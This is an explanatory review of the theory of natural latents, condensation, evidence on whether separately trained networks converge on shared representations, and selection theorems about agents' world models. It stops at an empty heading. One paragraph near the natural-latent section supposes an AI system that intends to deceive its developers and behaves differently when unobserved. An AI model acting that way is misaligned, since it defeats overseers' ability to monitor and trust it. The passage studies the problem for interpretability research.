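The candidate in Gemma-2-9B that nobody can interpret may represent something people have no concept for, or a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. The theory of natural latents is about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.

The theory grew out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the view that some fairly low-dimensional summaries are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. Temperature is the standard example, because predicting how a distant part of a gas will behave requires the temperature and almost nothing about individual molecules. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are also summaries of this kind. If so, an advanced AI system would probably have the concepts people use to explain what they want from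 it.

### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that the models agree on the probability of every outcome. The latent variables in the two models may still be completely different. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

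- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone reveals the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because a thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region, and two well-separated regions have nothing else in common.

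Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theory measures the errors in bits of entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. The mediation error is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy error for each part is the entropy that remains in Λ once that part is known.

### A coin tossed 100 times

Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it 100 times. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Let X₁ be the first 50 tosses, X₂ the last 50, and Λ the chosen coin's bias.

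Mediation holds exactly, because an observer who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half of the flips from the first. Without knowing the bias, an observer who saw many heads in the first half would expect many in the second.

Redundancy holds almost exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. That coin typically gives 40 heads and 10 tails in a half, for odds of 4^30, or about 10^18 to one. With shorter halves, the evidence is much weaker:

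| Tosses in each half | Chance that the majority points to the wrong coin | Entropy left in the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1 in 770,000 | 0.000005 bits |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.41 bits |
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits |

With three tosses in each half, the bias still mediates just as well, but it is no longer close to a natural latent. The last row shows why the tosses need grouping. If each of the 100 tosses were a separate part, every part would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The forum version of *Natural Latents* also recommends grouping because the proven error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

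If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, no batch of tosses would determine it exactly, but a coarser fact can still qualify as redundant. An example from the same version uses two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads than tails, mostly from coins that are nearly fair.

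### Why the translation exists

The central result is that if a latent Λ′ can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, it is a function of any latent Λ that mediates between them. Given a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But the two values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If Λ′ were red or blue with equal probability, for example, the two values would differ half the time. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

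In the approximate case, the errors add up:

entropy of Λ′ given Λ ≤ mediation error of Λ + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂

Suppose Alice's latent is the coin's bias and Bob's is any exact mediator. With 50 tosses in each half, his latent leaves at most 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about hers. With three tosses in each half, the bound is 0.81 bits out of a possible 1, a weak guarantee.

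If Alice's latent is natural, it can be recovered from each part, so it is a function of any mediator Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents have the guarantee, "absent further constraints". The argument allows Bob to memorise half the data, which would be an unusual way to model it. If Alice knew that his model was compact or fast to run, other latents might also be safe to translate.

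Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss, and let X₂ match it 90% of the time. A constant latent satisfies redundancy but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. A copy of X₁ explains all the shared information, but knowing X₂ still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the copy. An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations have some fact in common and are otherwise independent.

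There are reasons to expect different minds to use a natural latent when one exists. It contains the least information of any mediator, which should suit a system with limited capacity to transmit information. It also contains everything that can be recovered from each part, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. The forum version presents these reasons as intuitions. A proof would require a selection theorem showing that pressure to perform well leads systems to use natural latents.

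### A failed proof and its replacement

The conditions above define a *deterministic* natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell originally worked with a looser, *stochastic* kind, in which you need not be able to work out the latent from one part, as long as the other part adds no information about it. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", gave an example. The temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature.

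Stochastic natural latents apply more widely than deterministic ones but give messier results. In the March 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, a natural latent remained natural even with an irrelevant coin toss attached. The theorem also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are related only through the observations. The September version uses deterministic latents and avoids both complications.

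This would lose little generality if a nearly as good deterministic latent existed whenever a good stochastic one did. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be whether it is cold enough for fog. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, spent most of four months on the problem themselves, and published a proof in August 2025.

The proof was wrong. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through it for about 20 hours before they found the flaw. With Lorell's help, they showed that the error in one step could grow without limit. They still believed the conclusion. In numerical searches over pairs of two-valued variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

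In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof that covers any two observations with finitely many possible values. Language models wrote it with his guidance over about a month, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result is correct, but the first version allowed the deterministic errors to be 1,771 times as large as the stochastic ones. If the stochastic errors total 0.001 bits, the bound on the deterministic errors is 1.8 bits, which is more than the entropy of the coin's bias. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. The factor can't go below 1.948, so the worst case is slightly worse than Harwood and Gillen had found.

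The translation theorem never depended on the failed proof. The new result makes the theorem apply more widely, but nobody has yet turned the Lean code into an explanation of why the result is true. Lorell and others want a smaller factor partly because they expect a tighter proof to be more informative. For now, one of the main results of a theory meant to give simple accounts of concepts relies on a search by general-purpose models.

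### The same predictions about the same parts

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, though only about X₁ and X₂. Networks trained on the same text do approach the same predictions, but for AI safety the worrying case is a system that predicts much better than people do. Such a system may disagree with people about the observations for which they need a translation.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Imagine two particles that are always both at +1 or both at −1. The position of either particle reveals where both are, so the shared position is a natural latent. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass, which is +1 or −1, and the distance between the particles, which is always 0. These two parts share no information, because the distance reveals nothing about the centre of mass, so the shared position is no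 longer a natural latent.

Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring patches. Critics reply that the centre of mass is an ordinary variable in physics. Locality seems a good enough answer for gases and gears, but it helps less with promises or theorems, where it isn't obvious which patches of the world would be the parts.

### Useless latents and unreadable ones

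Not every natural latent is a concept worth having. If a factory stamps the same batch number on two unrelated components, the number is a perfect natural latent over them. A particular cat's genome is close to a natural latent over that cat's cells. An agent that recorded every such latent would have more than it could handle.

One reply is that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The features that all cats share appear in millions of places, while one cat's genome appears in only one animal, so an agent without other information should expect the shared features to matter more. But a mouse that lives near one particular cat has good reason to care about that cat. The theorem doesn't rank latents by importance, so the ranking has to come from what the agent needs.

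A second problem, which Wentworth has accepted, is that the results don't cover how minds encode their concepts. If Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of Alice's, hers is a function of his, as the theorem guarantees, but she can't compute it without the key. The forum version similarly leaves agents with "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents", and that work is most of the problem for anyone inspecting a neural network.

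The theory also doesn't divide information into separate concepts. Any patch of a spinning metal gear reveals the gear's rotation speed and temperature, so the natural latent over the patches is this pair of numbers. But any reversible scrambling of the pair contains the same information, so the theorem doesn't single out speed and temperature as the two concepts.

### Windows, trees and the number three

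Wentworth's theorems from before 2023 applied to infinite collections of variables. Critics objected that there are only finitely many windows, and that the theorems didn't give even approximate results for finite cases. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and later admitted they had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it holds for two finite observations and gives explicit errors.

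It remains unclear which everyday concepts satisfy the conditions. The concept of an oak looks promising, because a person who has examined one oak closely knows a good deal about what to expect from the next. Numbers look much worse. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but no one could infer the number from any one of them alone. A possible reply is to count whole groups of three objects as the parts, but choosing those groups already relies on the number three.

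Loosening the conditions enough for "window" to qualify might also admit many other latents. Which of them a mind adopted would then depend on its architecture, training and goals, and the hypothesis would be much weaker.

Small errors may also matter. Suppose Bob's latent leaves a 0.1% chance of being wrong about one of Alice's yes-or-no concepts. The remaining entropy is only 0.011 bits, but if the concept is "this action would harm someone", the exceptions could be the cases that matter most. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases applies here because the theory measures errors as averages.

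### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from a similar question but allows many latents at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by describing an information desk. A clerk answers visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text fetched.

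Suppose the answers to questions A and B both need the same 10 pages of background, and each also needs 5 pages of its own. The table shows how many pages the clerk fetches under three arrangements.

| Visitor asks | One notebook for everything | One notebook per question | A shared notebook and two private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | 20 | 30 | 20 |

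The last arrangement has the lowest possible cost in every row. The first would be good enough for ordinary compression, which minimises only the total length. In the probabilistic version of the theory, latent variables replace the notebooks and bits of entropy replace the pages. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the cost equals the information in the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond to each other.

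Condensation can separate concepts that a single natural latent lumps together. If the air around the gear has the same temperature but doesn't rotate, temperature belongs in a notebook with more tags than the one for speed. The separation is only partial, because the theorem matches each notebook in combination with those that carry all its tags and more. Condensation also keeps details that matter to only one question, in private notebooks, while a natural latent leaves them out.

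Despite these differences, condensation is largely a generalisation of natural latents. In a perfect condensation, any single answer must reveal every latent that contributes to it, which is also the redundancy condition for natural latents. Proofs from March 2026 show that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. The two approaches differ more in their motives than in their mathematics. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to ask what agents can have in common without assuming that one representation is correct. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's theorems describe conditions under which there is one correct set of latents.

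Both theories have trouble with information that exists only in combinations of variables. In the RRXOR process, for example, the third bit of each triple is the XOR of the first two. No two of these bits share any information, but any two determine the third. A latent that made all three independent would have to determine all of them, and it could not be recovered from any single bit, so there is no exact natural latent over the three. Perfect condensation also fails, because if each bit has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three must read 3 bits to get answers that contain only 2. Demski gives this kind of interaction as the basic reason why even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible.

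Demski also concedes that condensation ignores the cost of computation and that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. The encryption problem therefore remains.

### Few tests on trained networks

In 2023, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, critics complained that there had been no major experiments. Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. He said he didn't yet know which quantities to measure, and that a premature experiment could easily measure the wrong thing. That was a fair reason to wait, but it is weaker now that the definitions are precise.

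The August 2025 post suggests a test in which researchers search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any such triple contains a stochastic natural latent, and the deterministic fact that the three share would be a candidate for a concept. Nobody seems to have published such a search on a large network. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme.

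The closest work on real networks comes from other research programmes. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model's internal representation is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts. One assumption is that the context almost determines the concepts, so they have little entropy given the context. This resembles redundancy but is easier to satisfy, because only the whole context has to reveal the concepts, not each part separately. Since the proof assumes this property, the theorem isn't evidence that real concepts have it.

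*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports a search for high-level variables in a small network that had learned a divisibility task. The researchers didn't specify these variables in advance. One variable the method found had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept people would use to solve the task. On another measure, two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for the controls. The low scores are hard to interpret, because the network may solve the problem in another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. The method looks for variables that play a causal role, so the experiment didn't test mediation or redundancy between parts of the world.

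Other evidence is less direct. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have largely identified the concept before they hear the word. They also cite similarities between the internal representations of different networks. Both facts fit the hypothesis, but they could also arise because similar brains, or similar networks trained on similar data, share the same biases.

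### How much a natural latent can hold

Sutton's complexity claim doesn't necessarily rule out a simple theory of learned concepts, because the definition of a natural latent is simple even when a particular latent is complex. For example, the genome that a cat's cells share is billions of letters long, yet it satisfies the definition about as well as temperature does. In this theory, concepts also come from the outside world, which is where Sutton says the complexity comes from. Two minds could share a concept that neither they nor any theorist could describe briefly.

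The natural abstraction hypothesis is more open to challenge because it includes two further claims, that the summaries are fairly low-dimensional and that they include the concepts people care about. The theorem supports neither claim. Whether the world contains many compact natural latents is an empirical question, and temperature is an unusually favourable case.

Mediation is the harder condition to satisfy in complicated data because the latent has to account for everything the parts have in common. The two halves of a detective novel share a language, a setting and a cast, and either half reveals most of these. But they also share a plot, and a clue in the first half makes one ending more likely without settling it. So the latent violates redundancy if it includes the ending and mediation if it leaves the ending out.

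Redundancy creates the same difficulty for some of the things safety researchers most want to find. An AI system's intention to deceive its developers might affect its behaviour only when nobody is watching. No natural latent over its supervised and unsupervised behaviour would then contain the intention, because it could not be inferred from the supervised behaviour alone.

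## Whether different networks learn the same representations

If natural latents are common and training tends to find them, separately trained networks should learn similar concepts. Researchers call this universality, and Simon and colleagues cite it as one reason to expect a theory of deep learning. But the idea conflates three claims: that networks behave alike, that their internal representations are similar by some measure, and that they share concepts people also have.

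### Behaviour, representations and concepts

Two networks can behave identically and still represent their inputs differently. For example, suppose one network copies two input numbers into its hidden layer and outputs their sum. A second network multiplies the first number by 10 when copying it into the hidden layer, then divides it by 10 before adding, so it always gives the same output as the first network. In the first network's hidden layer, the input (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 3). The second network represents (1, 0) as (10, 0), so there (0, 0) is closer to (0, 3).

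Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the perfect solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer. These solutions vary so much that they could pick one in which the hidden representations of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks with the same hidden layer can also use it to compute different things. Requiring a network to tolerate small random changes to its weights removes most of the freedom in the hidden representations, because the similarities between them then have to reflect the task. Requiring it to tolerate noisy inputs or generalise well does not. So good performance alone can't explain why trained networks have similar representations, if they do.

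The last layer of a language model is more constrained. Under a mild condition, two models that assign exactly the same probabilities have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that when the probabilities are only close, the representations can be far from linearly related, however small the KL divergence. Training never makes two models' predictions match exactly, and some of the image classifiers the researchers trained had quite dissimilar representations despite being about equally accurate.

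Similar representations need not be human concepts either. Two image networks might store the same thousand weighted sums of pixel values without any of the sums matching a word in any language. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. An activation that rises for horses and for cows on dark nights could stand for "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or for "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right.

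### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the networks may have different widths and nothing matches up their units. They compare relations between inputs instead. A popular measure, mutual nearest neighbours, works like this for a vision model and a language model:

1. Collect n pictures with captions.
2. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and record a vector for each.
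3. For each item, list its k nearest neighbours in each model.
4. Calculate the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, and average it over all items.

With k = 2, a lighthouse scores 0.5 if its neighbours are "cliff" and "harbour" in one model and "harbour" and "ferry" in the other. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction can lower the score. The two adding networks compute the same function, but they score 2/3 on their three inputs with k = 1.

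### The same picture from the same noise

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the same 10,000 samples of noise to seven diffusion models, including convolutional networks and a transformer, all trained on the same small photographs. They then compared the models' images in pairs, using a separate network designed to detect copies. Even the two least similar models produced matching images about 70% of the time. Two older types of image generator, GANs and VAEs, showed little agreement. Diffusion models with different architectures agreed much less when filling in the missing part of a picture.

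The models trained on little data agreed because they had all memorised the same photographs, but with more data they also agreed on new images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) found that two networks, each trained on enough images, learned nearly the same function even when they had no training images in common.

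This is striking evidence that networks behave alike, but it doesn't show what they represent. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, suggest that networks agree partly because their datasets share simple statistics. They trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. A linear formula that used only the average face and the covariance of the pixels (how each pair of pixel values varies together) predicted much of the content of the images the networks generated. Both sets had nearly the same average and covariance, and when the researchers split the data so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less. The formula can't be the whole explanation, since images closer to its prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24). Still, networks can agree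 for reasons unrelated to features such as noses or smiles, and datasets with no image in common may share most of the properties that make networks agree.

### Pictures and captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim of universality in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and Huh and colleagues treat pictures and text as two shadows of the same world.

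Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, which means 1.6 out of ten neighbours were shared, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

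They suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also derive convergence in an idealised case, where a network learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity it should assign to observations a and b is

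ln [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 10% of time windows, and appear together in 5%, their similarity is ln 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so both networks learn a similarity of 1.6. The derivation fails if a sentence leaves out something the picture contains, as nearly every caption does. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions made the models' representations more similar.

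*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the models align but rejects the Platonic reading. A probability distribution over events is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

The paper's best evidence that networks share human concepts concerns colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and separately by language models' representations of colour words. Both arrangements resembled how people perceive colours. However, people who see colours wrote the language models' training text, so their perception may have shaped it.

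### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. The first is width, which especially affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) that use the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For two independent sets of n random d-dimensional vectors, CKA is about d/(d + n). With n = 1,024, that is 0.2 at 256 dimensions and 0.8 at 4,096. Real activations are less random, but width inflates their similarity scores too.

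The second reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. The score that only 5% of the results exceed becomes the threshold:

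corrected score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Any raw score below the threshold becomes 0. With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
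|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

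### Which items, how far apart, and how many

CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways, since CKA compares the whole dataset using exact similarities, while the neighbour score compares small regions and ignores distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* To compare whole datasets without distances, they joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that both trees contained. After the same correction, better models still shared more links. When they also required the lengths to match, the trend weakened for both trees and neighbourhoods. So the models seem to converge on which items are related, across the whole dataset as well as locally, but much less on how closely.

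Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a more serious limit. When they enlarged the dataset from 1,024 items to 15 million but still compared ten nearest neighbours, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the dataset, and a picture of a car may have few other vehicles to be near. Among millions, the closest match in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the closest match in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset, the score for vision and language stayed stable, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories.

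Agreement between language and vision models may also have stopped rising as language models become more capable. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, and the recent ones that scored highest on reasoning benchmarks did not match vision models as well as the old trend predicted. Better captions improved agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes that studies in this debate apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. But their results are compatible. Vision and language models group roughly the same things together, while the distances between them and the details differ.

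### The same world or the same data

Huh and colleagues attribute convergence to the structure of the world. The rival explanation is that networks are trained in similar ways on overlapping, human-made data. Many language models are trained on the same web pages. Photographs and captions share no files, but people tend to choose the same things to photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' preference for human-like systems may also contribute.

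Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested part of the rival explanation. They trained pairs of small networks on datasets with a controlled overlap, and similarity generally rose with the overlap. In another experiment, both networks saw identical images of coloured shapes and digits but were trained on different labels, so one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The networks became more similar as their labels had more in common, so identical images alone were not enough to make them fully alike. Similarity was most closely tied to overlap when both data and tasks overlapped. These networks were tiny by current standards, and each pair had the same architecture, so the experiments don't rule out that the world's structure matters more at larger scale.

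The two explanations are hard to separate with existing models because human data are also data about the world. A better test would use two simulated worlds, with different objects and physics, and two ways of collecting data in each. One camera could film whatever human players choose to look at, and another could point in random directions. Experimenters would train networks on each of the four combinations, with the same architecture, objective and amount of data, and compare them on a large, neutral set of test scenes.

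If networks converge because they model the same world, they should become more alike as they grow, even when their data come from different cameras. The difference between networks trained on different cameras should persist if convergence instead comes from shared data. Repeating the test with other architectures and learning rules would show how much similar training contributes. The experimenters could also look for human concepts in the networks trained on data from the random camera, which no person selected. The face experiment by Wang and colleagues is a small step toward this test. It showed that changing the selection of images reduces agreement, but not whether more data or larger networks would restore it.

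### Shared structure and simple structure

If different networks learn the same representations because of the structure of the world, that would help theories that describe trained networks. General methods would be finding this shared structure without having it built in. Researchers could study it in one network and expect to find it in the next, whoever had built it. That would count somewhat against the complexity claim, because arbitrary contents should differ from one network to another.

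But a shared structure can still be complex, like the genome that a cat's cells share. Evidence against the complexity claim has to come from structure that is both shared and compact, and Koepke and colleagues found some. When they kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, the agreement between vision and language models on the similarities between pictures was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the rest, so it wasn't noise. The two kinds of model thus share the compact part, while much of the detail is specific to pictures or to text.

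The diffusion models are also a mixed case. The formula that predicts much of their output fits on one line, but it uses the covariance of the pixels, which comes from the data. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that covariance has about 4.7 million separate entries.

If shared data are the main cause, universality would still be useful, since a method for inspecting one language model would probably work on others trained on the same text. But it would be weaker evidence against the complexity claim, because the regularities would come from human photographs and writing and might not appear in the systems Sutton expects next, which would learn from their own experience.

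## World models and goals in trained agents

Idealised agent theory was about goals and choices, whereas most research on trained networks is about their knowledge. A network that predicts text can have beliefs and share concepts with other networks without pursuing any goal. But developers now also train networks to act, which revives two older questions about what an agent must contain to act well and how anyone could identify its goals.

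### From rationality to success

A selection theorem shows that any system that performs well enough in training must have a certain structure. The classic theorems about ideal agents start from rules that a rational agent ought to follow, such as never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A selection theorem instead starts from good performance, so it can be applied to a trained network by measuring how well the network performs, without having to argue that the network is rational.

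An early attempt, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that some best regulator chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. That function may be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that this is much weaker than the theorem's famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

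Richens and Everitt studied an agent that makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An experimenter intervenes on the environment, for example by forcing a variable to take some value. The agent knows about the intervention but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected score it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. They proved that if the regret is zero for every intervention in a large class, including random mixtures of interventions, the agent's decisions reveal the causes of everything that affects the score.

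In a made-up example, a system earns a point for correctly predicting whether a machine is faulty. An engineer breaks a share m of the machines at random, and the system knows m. If a fraction q of the other machines are faulty anyway, the total fault rate is m + (1 − m)q, and the best prediction changes from "working" to "faulty" when this rate passes 1/2. If the system's prediction changes at m = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. When the engineer also runs every machine hot, the prediction changes at m = 0.167, so q must have risen to 0.4. The system's answers therefore show that heat causes faults and doesn't merely accompany them.

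When regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be lost. The theorem also has two demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not change the environment. The second condition excludes most of what people mean by acting, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be proved without it.

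### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. In the paper's theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

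The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of steps such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or several such sequences joined by "or". The number of steps is the goal's depth. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

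To recover p for one transition, a researcher sets goals about repeated trials. In each trial, the agent returns to s, takes action a and either lands in s′ (a success) or doesn't. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

- begin with action a, and then have at most k successes;
- begin with a different action, b, and then have more than k successes.

The agent's first action shows which of these it is attempting, and that choice gives information about p. The researcher raises k from zero until the agent switches to "at most k". Dividing that k by the number of trials gives an estimate of p. With p = 0.3 and ten trials, the chances are as follows.

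| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives the right answer, 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse option if that option has at least half the chance of the better one. This agent could therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4.

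In general, Richens and colleagues proved that

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten trials has depth 21, because it starts with one action and each trial adds two steps. For p = 0.3, the bound is as follows.

| Goal depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 201 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 20,001 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Long goals can make up for low competence. With 10,000 trials and k not close to 3,000, the worse option almost always fails, so even an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate has to avoid it.

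The theorem is less informative about rare events. If p is 0.001, the most likely result of 100 trials is no successes, so a perfect agent always bets on "at most k" and the estimate is zero. With goals of this length, a one-in-a-thousand accident and an impossible one get the same estimate, which is a drawback for anyone using the recovered model to check safety.

The result also does not hold for agents that only have to bring about the right next state, so world models are necessary only when goals have several steps. An agent with a one-step goal needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices put no useful limit on the probability that any action leads to a particular state.

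### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for them. This is encouraging because real systems also perform well on some goals and badly on others.

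However, these agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a world model that designers put there, but not that an agent without a built-in model acquires one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

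The theorem's assumptions also don't closely match the systems people build. A language model acting as an agent sees only part of its environment, and nobody has checked its performance on goals like "at most 30 successes in 100 trials". Follow-up work has relaxed some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability and stochasticity, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

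### From behaviour to what is inside

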